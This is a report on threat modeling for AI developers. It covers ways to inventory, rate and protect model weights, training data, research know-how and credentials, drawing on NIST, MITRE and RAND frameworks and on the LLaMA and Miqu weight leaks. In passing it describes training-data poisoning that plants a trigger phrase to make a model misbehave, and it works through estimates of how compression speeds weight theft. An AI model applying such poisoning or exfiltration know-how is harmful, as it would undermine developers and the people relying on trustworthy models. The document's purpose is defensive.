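# Asset-centric threat modeling for AI developers: weights, code, research and training data

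## What asset-centric threat modeling is

Asset-centric threat modeling is a way of planning security that starts with a list of what an organization must protect. For each item, the analyst identifies the harm that would follow if the wrong people obtained it, then where it is stored and how it moves, and finally sets rules for who may access it. For a company that trains frontier AI models (the most capable models of their day), the list includes the trained models, the research and code behind them, the training data, and the keys and accounts that give access to the systems holding all of these.

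In this report, an asset is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would harm the organization, including systems and people's knowledge as well as files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary has several definitions, ranging from "anything that can be transferred" to one that covers data, personnel, devices, systems and facilities. The broader definition suits AI developers better because much of their knowledge about building models is in their researchers' heads.

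A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, what can go wrong and what the organization will do about it. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), written for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, surveys twelve methods for producing one. It recommends none over the others, since the choice depends on the needs of the project. Its only firm advice is to start early, so that a team can fix a weakness in the design before the repair becomes expensive.

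Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* sorts threat modeling methods by where the analyst starts. An asset-focused analyst evaluates the risk to each asset and concentrates protection on the critical ones. An attacker-focused analyst starts with possible attackers, their motives and their means, and looks for entry points they could use. A system-focused analyst examines every process, data store and data flow in the design. Practitioners disagree about which starting point is best, and some methods combine them.

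### The five steps

The analyst lists the assets and rates how much harm would result if each were stolen, altered or lost. The analyst then finds every place that holds each asset, traces how it moves, and sets rules for each class of asset.

Listing assets requires deciding what counts as one item. "The model" is too broad an entry because it covers both the weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do, and the architecture, the structure into which those numbers fit. RAND (2024), an American research organization, pointed out in its study of weight security that the architecture is far less information than the weights, small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more employees need to know it. The two need different protection, so they belong in separate entries.

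The second step, rating the harm, relies on an old division of security into three properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can get at the data. Someone who copies the weights of an unreleased model breaches confidentiality, and the developer may not notice, because its own copy still works. Integrity means, in the wording of Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, that data and resources are "only changed in appropriate ways by appropriate people". An intruder who slips doctored examples into the training data, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears, does serious damage without stealing anything. Availability means that data and systems are ready when people need them. If a developer loses the only key to its encrypted checkpoints (the copies of a model that it saves during training), training cannot resume from them, even though nobody has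 read or changed them. The properties can overlap. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* counts destruction as a loss of integrity, so an attacker who wipes the checkpoints breaches both integrity and availability.

That standard, which applies to US federal agencies, also supplies a scale. NIST rates the potential harm to each property as low, moderate or high, corresponding to a limited, a serious, or a severe or catastrophic effect on operations, assets or individuals. Each type of information then gets three ratings. For the weights of an unreleased model a developer might write:

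{(confidentiality, high), (integrity, high), (availability, moderate)}

The last rating would assume good backups. If the developer later publishes the weights, the first rating no longer applies. RAND accordingly sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model. The integrity rating should stay the same, because people who download the model still need to receive the real one.

These ratings are judgments, and some depend on who the thief is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's study of the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, notes that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without them could still sell it to someone who has them. Ratings also need revisiting because, according to the study, some innovations give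 an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. The few assets whose compromise would do the most damage are the organization's crown jewels, a label RAND gives to model weights.

Next comes the search for every place that holds each asset. NIST makes the general case in a draft guide to data classification, on which it took public comments until March 30, 2026: an organization has to understand where its sensitive data resides in order to protect it, and that data may be scattered across file repositories, large data stores and emails. For weights, RAND considered five environments:

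- the systems that train the model
- the research environment, where staff experiment on trained models
- internal deployment, for the company's own use
- the public interface through which customers send requests
- premises where another organization runs the model independently.

A forgotten copy in one location can undo the protection of all the others, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes a thief could use. Know-how is harder to pin down than weights because a single training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and as something its developers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that each form is open to a different kind of theft: copying the code, taking the document, or drawing the answer out of someone in conversation.

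Assets also move, and analysts usually trace them with a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, stores and outside parties and the data that passes between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labeling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. The diagram also marks trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the organization trusts to different degrees, such as the public internet and a private network. Requests that cross a trust boundary often need a check on who is asking and whether they have permission, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted. An analyst tracing model weights would find each trust boundary between the machines that train the model and the machines that answer customers, and check what prevents a copy from being sent elsewhere at that point.

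In the fifth step, the analyst turns the results of the earlier steps into rules. Writing a separate policy for every file would be impractical, so the analyst groups assets with similar ratings into protection tiers, each with one set of security requirements. Trike, a 2005 audit framework included in Shevchenko and colleagues' survey, provides one way to record who may do what. The analyst draws a grid with assets as columns and actors as rows, divides each cell into four actions (creating, reading, updating and deleting), and marks each action as allowed, disallowed or allowed under stated rules. In the cell for researchers and unreleased weights, a developer might disallow deleting and allow reading only through an approved program.

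Controls can't always be matched neatly to assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe whole security postures instead of matching individual controls to types of insight. They reasoned that one insight often exists in several forms at once, so a table of matches would be incomplete and possibly misleading. For example, a rule that covers only the code repository doesn't protect the same insight in a document or conversation.

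### NIST's draft on data-centric threat modeling

The closest thing to an official statement of the method is NIST's draft Special Publication 800-154. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, define their subject as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of both attack and defense for selected data within a system. They offer it to organizations that would otherwise rely solely on conventional "best practice" recommendations. Their procedure has four steps:

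1. Identify and characterize the system and the data of interest.
2. Identify and select the attack vectors (the paths an attacker could take) that the model will include.
3. Characterize the security controls that could mitigate those attack vectors.
4. Analyze the resulting threat model.

The first step covers most of what the five-step version spreads over four steps. The analyst picks the data, decides which of the three security properties matter for it, and records where the system holds it and how it moves. The analyst then considers the attacker in the second step and the defenses in the third, and weighs them together in the fourth so that the organization can decide which changes are worth making.

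The draft fits AI developers well, but not completely. It covers selected data in a particular system, whereas a developer's asset list covers the whole company and includes knowledge that no system stores. The draft also has limited authority because NIST still lists it as an initial public draft. NIST published it in March 2016, closed the comment period that April, and said in January 2025 that it plans to finalize the text.

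### How a frontier model is made, and the assets each stage creates

Work on a model begins with enormous quantities of text, code, images and other data. Developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so RAND considers their control over it less exclusive than their control over the weights. The raw data may therefore not be secret, but the cleaned and filtered dataset and the methods used to select it may be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count these selection methods among the insights worth protecting.

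In pretraining, the developer runs a program that repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in that collection. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. The weights start as more or less random numbers and end up encoding a great deal about language and the world. This takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of money. In 2024, RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the end, the developer has a set of base weights, along with checkpoints, training code, settings, and the results of experiments, including the failed ones, which would help a competitor avoid the same mistakes.

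A base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers post-train it. Staff or other models judge which of several answers is better, and developers use these judgments, called preference data, to steer the model toward the preferred kind of answer. Developers also build reinforcement-learning environments, each consisting of a task, a simulated setting and a scoring program that rewards the model for success. The preference data, the environments, the post-trained weights and the recipe for the whole process are all new assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that post-training techniques can bring large jumps in capability at low cost, which makes the recipe attractive to anyone who already has a base model.

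Developers evaluate a model by testing its skill, reliability and dangerous abilities during training, and more intensively before release. Evaluation produces private test questions, scoring programs and reports. Some of these reports are effectively instructions for making the model misbehave. If the test questions leak into the training data, the model can score well because it has seen the answers, and the developer loses a reliable measurement.

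The last stage is inference serving, in which the developer runs the finished model to answer requests from users or other programs. This requires working copies of the weights on many machines that have to stay reachable. RAND notes that the need for constant online availability limits how far a developer can isolate a commercial model. Serving also adds the software that handles requests, the engineering techniques that make answers cheaper and faster, and the users' prompts and the model's replies, which may contain other people's secrets.

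Every stage also depends on passwords, cryptographic keys and the systems that verify identities. These are meta-assets. They have little value in themselves, but an attacker who gains control of one may gain access to many other assets.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the writing on AI security uses a scale that RAND introduced in 2024, which runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5. Each level is defined by the kind of attack it can likely stop. SL1 covers attacks by a single amateur with at most several days and $1,000. SL2 covers a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 covers a crime syndicate of about ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, or a company insider. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, with about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. SL5 covers most top-priority operations by the most capable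 states, with up to 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion. RAND judged in mid-2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The levels are cumulative and mainly measure protection against theft, rather than tampering or outages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use WSL for the levels as they apply to weights and ISL for insights, since a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 on its weights and only ISL2 on its research.

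## Crown jewels analysis and classification in government and industry

In a study about theft, RAND calls model weights crown jewels. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, uses the same phrase for assets whose failure would keep an organization from doing its work. MITRE has used its method for finding these assets, Crown Jewels Analysis, on projects for the Air Force, the Navy and the Missile Defense Agency. According to MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis*, one reason for the method is that building every computer asset to keep running through an attack is not cost-effective, so an organization has to find the ones its mission cannot do without.

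Governments also classify information by the harm its disclosure would cause, which is different from how much an organization's work depends on it. An AI developer needs to assess both, since its work would stop without some assets and a thief could use others.

### From the mission down to the machines

Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, explained the method to hospitals preparing for ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. The analyst builds a model with four layers:

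1. Mission objectives are the outcomes the organization exists to achieve, such as delivering healthcare. A typical model has three to six.
2. Operational tasks are the activities that achieve those outcomes, such as admitting patients. A model usually has 20 to 100.
3. System functions are what computers must do to support the tasks, such as retrieving a patient's ID and admission history. There are typically 25 to 125.
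4. Cyber assets are the hardware, software and data that perform the functions, such as the patient management system. There are typically 40 to 200.

Few people know all four layers, so the analyst has to ask different groups. Fitzpatrick recommends asking senior managers about the objectives, senior healthcare experts about the tasks, and IT staff and operators about the functions and assets.

Managers next compare the objectives two at a time, and the analyst converts their answers into weights that add up to 1. In Fitzpatrick's invented hospital, delivering healthcare gets 0.348, meeting standards of care 0.279, fair access 0.199 and staying cost-effective 0.174. The experts then score each link between neighboring layers by what would happen to the upper item if the lower one failed. The default score is 95 if the upper item would fail too, 70 if it would run in a degraded state even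 with a workaround, 30 if a documented and practiced workaround would keep it going, and 0 if nothing would change. A task's weight is the sum of each objective's weight multiplied by the task's score for that objective. The analyst repeats this calculation for each layer down to the assets.

These weights can be misleading. Suppose the failure of task A would make fair access impossible but affect nothing else. Its weight is 0.199 × 95, or about 19. Task B supports all four objectives, but staff have a workaround for each, so its weight is 30. Task B ranks higher, although only task A's failure would make an objective fail. Fitzpatrick warns that the weights show general importance and do not measure impact on their own. MITRE's software therefore runs a separate impact analysis that simulates each asset's failure in turn and traces the consequences up to the objectives. An asset whose failure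 would make a major objective fail is a crown jewel in MITRE's sense, even if people rarely use it.

The finished model is a dependency map, which an analyst can read downward to find dependencies or upward to find the impact of a failure. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) gives a simplified example for electric power. Reading downward, the analyst sees that supplying power safely depends on monitoring its distribution. Monitoring depends on a connection between the control equipment and the ordinary IT systems, and that connection depends on a gateway, the device that joins the two networks. Reading upward, the analyst sees that if the gateway fails, the connection breaks, operators lose some of their ability to monitor distribution, and the power supply may become less safe.

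The upward reading is also useful during an attack. *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness* (Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo) describes a NATO scenario in which security staff suspect an intruder on a server and recommend disconnecting it. The server also hosts the chat service that medical evacuation teams rely on, and a mission is about to begin in the area. The commander has to weigh the risk of leaving the server on against the risk of hindering evacuations. Their model also records whether an item needs all of its dependencies or only one. If either a primary or a backup server is enough, losing one does little harm, but a critical dependency with no alternative is a single point of failure.

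### A small map for an AI developer

For an AI developer, the mission objective might be "train and release a model". A much reduced map of the layers below it could look like this:

| Operational task | System functions | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the training run | Schedule work across chips; save and reload checkpoints | Training cluster, scheduler, checkpoint storage |
| Decide whether the model is fit for release | Run evaluations; store the results | Evaluation servers, private test questions |
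| Put the approved version into service | Confirm that the file is the approved one; copy it to the serving machines | Signing service, model store, serving cluster |
| All of the above | Verify identities; find other machines by name; keep clocks in step | Identity system, name server, time server |

A list based on what staff consider valuable would probably leave out the time server, which holds no secrets, costs little and only sets other machines' clocks. But encrypted connections rely on certificates that are valid only between two dates, and many login systems reject a request whose timestamp is off by more than a few minutes. If the time server sends out a badly wrong time, machines may stop accepting one another's credentials. The training job might then be unable to save its checkpoints, and the serving machines might be unable to fetch the approved model. Kertzner and colleagues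 include timing, addressing and authentication among the supporting functions in their method, so the resulting map includes assets like the time server.

The damage also depends on how the time server fails. If it stops responding, the other clocks drift slowly, and the developer probably has time to repair it. A server that gives the wrong time does more damage, and MITRE's definition of a crown jewel covers this case because it includes assets that fail to perform as intended. A second time server helps only if it has an independent source. Otherwise, the map should show the shared source as a single point of failure.

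This map does not capture theft, however, because someone could copy a checkpoint without disrupting any task in the table. Fitzpatrick cites a 2009 extension of a related MITRE method that covers confidentiality. A developer could get a similar result by adding an objective, such as keeping exclusive control of unreleased weights. That objective would fail if a checkpoint were stolen, and the analyst could trace its dependencies down the map to specific storage systems and accounts.

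### FIPS 199 and the highest rating

NIST's categorization standard, also known as FIPS 199, covers theft as well as failure because its formula rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. For a type of information, confidentiality can also be "not applicable", as when the information is already public. Most systems hold several types of information, so an agency rates each type and then gives the system the highest value found for each property. This is the high-water mark rule. NIST illustrates it with the control system of a power plant:

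| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Control system under the rule | Low | High | High |
| Control system after managers' review | Moderate | High | High |

The formula gives a starting rating, which managers can adjust using their judgment. In the example, they raised the confidentiality rating because they thought the formula understated the harm from revealing how the system worked.

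Under the rule, an AI developer's machine gets a high confidentiality rating if it holds one unreleased checkpoint, even if the rest of its data is public. Moving the checkpoint may be cheaper than securing the machine to that level. NIST also requires agencies to protect password files and information about cryptographic keys to the level of the most critical or sensitive data on the system, so a meta-asset such as a key gets the same rating as what it unlocks.

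A companion standard, FIPS 200, uses the highest of the three ratings as the system's overall level. This makes it easier to choose a standard set of controls, but the overall level doesn't show which rating determined it. A store of secret weights and a time server could both be rated "high", although the weights mainly need protection from copying and the time server from tampering.

### The High Value Asset program

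The US government also keeps a shorter list of its most critical systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) started the effort in October 2015 in response to a growing number of incidents involving federal IT, according to the *High Value Asset Control Overlay* (2017) from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An early definition in CISA's *Securing High Value Assets* (2018) covered information and systems whose misuse, disclosure or disruption could significantly affect national security, the economy, public health or other national interests.

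Mulvaney (2018), in *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies*, replaced the single definition with three categories when he was director of OMB. An asset needs to fit only one:

- Informational value: the information, or the system that handles it, is worth a great deal to the government or to an adversary.
- Mission essential: without the asset, the agency would fail to carry out its primary essential functions on time.
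- Federal civilian enterprise essential: the asset serves a critical function in keeping the civilian agencies as a whole secure and resilient.

The categories apply well to an AI developer. Unreleased weights have informational value, the training cluster's scheduler is mission essential, and the identity system keeps the rest of the company secure. A developer that considered only informational value would miss the scheduler and the identity system.

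Agencies choose most of their own High Value Assets, although OMB and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can add to the list. DHS decides how often each asset needs an assessment. If assessors trace a weakness to obsolete technology or a critical design flaw, the agency has a year to produce a plan for updating the asset. If an agency decides not to fix a finding, its head must sign a letter that gives the reasons and accepts the risk. A company could easily copy this rule, which makes someone responsible for any known weakness left unfixed. CISA's *Secure High Value Assets (HVAs)* encourages organizations outside the federal government to take the same actions.

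### Classification, need-to-know and compartments

FIPS 199 and the High Value Asset program both exclude national security systems, such as those critical to military and intelligence operations. FIPS 199 also excludes classified information, which the government sorts into three levels under an older system. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

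A classification level reflects how much damage a leak would do, and a security clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level. Two further restrictions limit how much any one person can leak. To see a particular document, the person must need it for official work, a condition known as need-to-know. Agencies also place especially sensitive sources, techniques and programs in named compartments, which even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to enter. RAND applies the same idea to AI research.

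### Why the rankings differ

Crown Jewels Analysis measures how much the mission depends on an asset, while classification measures the damage from disclosing it. FIPS 199 and the High Value Asset program consider both. For example, an AI developer may depend heavily on its time server, even though disclosing the server's data would do little damage. The same developer may no longer need an archived checkpoint from late in the training of an unreleased model, because it has newer ones, but disclosing the old checkpoint could still do serious damage.

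| System | Time server | Archived checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Crown Jewels Analysis | Crown jewel, if there is no independent backup | Not a crown jewel |
| FIPS 199 (confidentiality, integrity, availability) | Low, high, moderate | High, low, low |
| High Value Asset categories | Qualifies as mission essential | Qualifies for informational value |
| Disclosure levels like those for classified information | Lowest level or none | Highest level |

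These ratings are illustrative, and the last row uses only the logic of classification, since a private company's weights are not normally classified information. A developer that ranked assets only by mission dependence might leave the archive on poorly protected storage because no current work needs it. If it ranked them only by secrecy, it might let too many people change the time server's settings. With separate ratings, the developer can avoid both mistakes and see which kind of protection each asset needs.

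### Over-classification and out-of-date maps

Over-classification means marking information as more secret than its contents justify. In August 2025, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the US classification system, called it a longstanding systemic problem. The office's inspections suggest some reasons. In fiscal year 2024, inspectors reviewed nine classification guides, which tell staff how to label each kind of information, and found eight deficient. Three guides either gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the user. At one agency, the guide met the requirements, but none of the employees whom inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

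Inspectors also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they examined, which came from only five agencies. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure is not a rate of over-classification.

Information can stay secret long after the reason for secrecy has weakened. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) gives the example of 9/11 Commission records, including 17 interview transcripts, that remained classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes. Members of the board, which advises the president and Congress, also took part in a panel that discussed how over-classification slows intelligence sharing.

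Agencies have tried several remedies. Some use email software that fills in the correct markings, and the Information Security Oversight Office recommends that other agencies do the same. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency turned its classification guide into a searchable online tool. The CIA has shown the board automated tools for declassification, and a university-affiliated laboratory is testing AI models for the same purpose. The board's report does not measure the gains from either. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 advocacy article from the Knight First Amendment Institute, still described overclassification as one of the least addressed failures of modern governance.

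A company could easily overclassify its documents too. An employee who puts a document in the top tier is barely affected by the extra caution, while colleagues who need the document lose time. US rules require classification guides to give the reason for classifying information and the date or event that ends the classification. An AI developer has good reason to adopt both requirements, since some of its research loses its value within weeks.

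Dependency maps have a different weakness: they go out of date. *Cyber Network Mission Dependencies* (Schulz, Kotson and Zipkin, 2015) examined 12 mapping tools for the US Air Force. Maps based on interviews took a long time to make and showed the network only at that moment. They could also be incomplete, since an expert might remember her workstation and main databases but forget the routing equipment or the single sign-on system, which lets staff use one login for many services. Maps built automatically from login records could miss switches and firewalls, which people generally don't log in to. In tests on control networks, one automated scanner found every known machine and an outside connection nobody had known about. The survey is more than a decade old, so today's tools may do better.

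Schulz and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches, with people mapping missions to network capabilities and software mapping those capabilities to machines. They also proposed giving each virtual machine a single purpose and grouping the machines by the capability they support, so that dependencies would be visible in the network's structure. They expected this restructuring to take five to ten years as organizations replaced old equipment. A third proposal was to switch assets off deliberately to see what stopped working, an idea they took from Netflix, which disabled live systems at random to test whether its service would keep running. An AI developer could try this on a small cluster before risking an expensive training run.

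An accurate map would also help an attacker, because it identifies the machines whose loss would do the most harm. Schulz and colleagues expected enemy intelligence services to target such maps and found no tool that dealt with the problem. The map therefore belongs on the developer's asset list, with a high confidentiality rating.

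## Model weights and where their copies are kept

A developer accumulates many copies of a model, including archived checkpoints, and a thief needs only one. RAND's 2024 study examined how someone could steal model weights and how a developer could prevent it. It set aside other assets, such as training data and source code, and explained why weights deserved attention first.

### How RAND studied weight theft

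RAND interviewed 32 experts, although its report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Twelve were security specialists from government and industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats.

The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories from the interviews and published sources. The vectors range from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that were not public. The experts then helped score how feasible each vector was for the five attacker classes that match SL1 to SL5. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach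 for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

The scores are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do. The scores also compare only ways of stealing weights, so they are not evidence that weights matter more than research or data. RAND based that claim on two arguments, one about how valuable weights are and one about how practical they are to protect.

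### Why weights are valuable

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights doesn't need the computing power, data and algorithms that went into building it. The thief still needs enough hardware to run the model, and also needs its architecture, which RAND thinks might be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated the running cost at less than $0.005 for about 750 words. The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

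This argument still looks sound in 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks areas of AI security by importance, drawing on more than 20 specialists in industry, government and civil society. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of critical AI assets came first. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights, code and data during processing, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The ranking is not a fully independent check on the 2024 study, because Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security company Irregular worked on both.

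However, a thief who copies the weights gets the model only as it was that day. A competitor would also want to know how to train its successor, which can't be learned from the weights alone.

### Whether weights are practical to protect

RAND also argues that weights are easier to protect than an architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice. Staff use weights constantly, but most uses don't require free access to the full set, so a developer can require staff to use software that returns a model's answers without releasing its weights.

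In reinforcement learning, programs called rollout engines run the current model to attempt tasks, and a trainer uses the results to adjust the weights. *ModelLess* (2026), which presents a system for running models on shared chips, describes how the trainer produces a new version of the weights at every step and sends it to the engines. Only the engines that have received that version hold copies of it. To add an engine, the system copies the weights from a working one, through shared memory on the same machine or directly over the network. An engine can serve as the source only after it has produced a successful response with that version, which prevents empty or outdated weights from spreading.

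Machines therefore read the full weights all the time, even if people seldom need to. RAND's argument still applies to most staff, although RAND noted that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings require full access. A transfer of several terabytes may be routine within a training cluster, so its size would not be evidence of theft. A transfer out of the cluster would be more suspicious.

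The size of the weights also offers less protection if a thief already has an earlier version. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes updating models on customers' devices by sending only the weights that have changed. It estimates that this would save 95–98% of the bandwidth for a minor update that changes 2–5% of the weights. A thief with the earlier version could save as much by copying only the changed weights.

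### Copies in the five environments

Training produces some of the largest copies. The developer holds the working weights in the memory of many chips and regularly saves checkpoints in case a machine fails. It may back up some checkpoints at a second site, which protects against loss but creates another place to secure. In reinforcement learning, the rollout engines hold more copies in memory. RAND warns that checkpoints can remain on disk after training without anyone knowing. It also cites a case from outside AI in which attackers reached Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment.

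In the research environment, staff fine-tune a trained model (train it further for a particular purpose), compress it or examine how it works. Each experiment can leave behind a full set of weights. A fine-tuned variant may retain most of the original's abilities, so protecting it less carefully than the original could expose them. Several variants together can also reveal the original. *LoREnc* (2026) cites an earlier method, Spectral DeTuning, that recovered a base model's weights from a collection of fine-tuned versions. The method exploits a common kind of fine-tuning that makes small, structured changes to the weights.

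Researchers may also make a temporary copy of the weights and forget to delete it. RAND compares this to the theft of a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The laptop held copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and active-duty personnel.

Evaluators may use a particularly dangerous copy of a model. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, calls for evaluation teams to have access to the versions with the fewest safety measures. One example is a "helpful-only" model, which a developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a version may never be released, and criminals could find it more useful than the public model. The code therefore also tells developers to consider the security risks of giving evaluators this access.

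A developer may deploy a model internally before the public can use it. The copies used internally include the replicas that answer requests, a test version and perhaps the previous version in case the new one fails. For sufficiently capable models, RAND advises against any separate interface that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring.

The public interface, or API, probably needs more copies than any other environment, because each replica can handle only a limited number of requests at once. The developer also needs stored copies from which to load the replicas, and customers may have their own fine-tuned variants. According to *CloakLM* (2026), developers control training clusters more tightly than serving, which extends across rented chips, shared data centers and different regions.

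In on-premises deployment, the partner running the model may make its own backups without the developer's knowledge. To limit such copying, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes that the developer encrypt the weights so that only one approved device can unlock them, and that the device load them into memory without saving them to disk. At SL3 and above, RAND would bar third-party services from accessing the weights at all, which would be hard to reconcile with many on-premises arrangements.

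All five environments eventually produce old disks. RAND points to several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. A developer can make the data on an encrypted disk unreadable by destroying every copy of the key.

### A trillion-parameter example

Consider a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger because it also saves information that the training program needs. In one common setup, each parameter requires:

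- 2 bytes for the working weight
- 4 bytes for a more precise version of the same weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that guide the next adjustment.

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the checkpoint. The exact figure depends on the training method. A thief who only wants to run the model can extract just the 2 TB of working weights.

The next table shows how many copies might exist at one time. The numbers are illustrative assumptions and do not describe a real developer. The public API and partners are assumed to use a compressed version with 1 byte per parameter.

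| Environment | Type of copy | Assumed number | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Resumable checkpoints | 10 | 14 TB | 140 TB |
| Training | Backup checkpoints | 3 | 14 TB | 42 TB |
| Training | Rollout engines, in memory | 20 | 2 TB | 40 TB |
| Research | Fine-tuned variants | 10 | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Research | Evaluation copies | 4 | 2 TB | 8 TB |
| Internal deployment | Serving replicas, in memory | 5 | 2 TB | 10 TB |
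| Public API | Stored copies in different regions | 6 | 1 TB | 6 TB |
| Public API | Serving replicas, in memory | 200 | 1 TB | 200 TB |
| On-premises deployment | Partner copies | 3 | 1 TB | 3 TB |
| Any | Old checkpoints on retired disks | 2 | 14 TB | 28 TB |
| **Total** | | **263** | | **497 TB** |

Public serving replicas account for more than three-quarters of the copies. They disappear from memory when the machines shut down, so the 38 stored copies are easier to forget. There could also be many more checkpoints. If the developer saved one every hour during a 90-day training run and kept them all, the 2,160 checkpoints would take up about 30,000 TB. The storage cost gives the developer a reason to delete most of them.

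Compression makes each copy easier to steal. RAND warns that a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per parameter. A thief could therefore compress the weights before taking them, even if the developer never uses a compressed version. Part of a model might also be useful to a thief. Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parts of the model for each piece of text, and RAND thinks that even 25% of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. This is much less certain than the usefulness of a compressed copy.

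| What the thief takes | Size | Copying time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Resumable checkpoint | 14 TB | 31 hours |
| Weights at 2 bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 4.4 hours |
| Weights at 1 byte per parameter | 1 TB | 2.2 hours |
| Weights at 4 bits per parameter | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 0.125 TB | 17 minutes |

RAND advises developers who limit outgoing data to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. For this model, that means planning as if the weights took up 200 GB or less. Compression also reduces the hardware a thief needs. With 80 GB of memory per chip, just holding the weights would take 25 chips at 16 bits per parameter but 7 at 4 bits.

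### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited press coverage of Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The leaked copy appears to have come from this release, so an approved recipient probably held it. Meta did not publicly name the person responsible, but it said some people had tried to get around its approval process. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 GB at 2 bytes each, so it could fit on an ordinary portable drive.

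In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He also said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognize its model. Mistral had built the model by further training Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published.

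In both cases, the developer had apparently given the copy to someone outside the company, so better protection of its own training systems would not have prevented the leak. A record of recipients or a watermark might help trace a leaked copy, but neither can recover it once other people have downloaded it. The two leaks are also weak evidence about the security of more closely guarded weights, because the developers had already shared these models and a secret theft might never become public.

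### Keeping fewer copies and recording them

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. It considers this a prerequisite for many other protections, since a developer cannot encrypt, monitor or delete a copy it does not know about.

RAND's advice becomes stricter at higher security levels. At SL2, the developer would keep weights on servers and off laptops, and would either block unauthorized copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, it would store weights in a few centrally managed locations. Training, research and public serving could each have a separate copy, but each new full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval would cover a set number of copies, and the developer would record the copying.

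*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar proposal for a different purpose. It suggests keeping a model's weights in the data center where the developer trained it, and perhaps a few others, so that outside inspectors could monitor all use of the model. This would be difficult for a developer that serves customers from rented machines in many regions, but it could still delete copies it has no current use for. In the trillion-parameter example, deleting seven of the ten training checkpoints and both old checkpoints on retired disks would remove nine stored copies without affecting customers.

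When weights are stored centrally, a fire, software error or intruder at one site could affect more of the remaining copies, so the developer still needs a separate backup with the same protection as the main copy.

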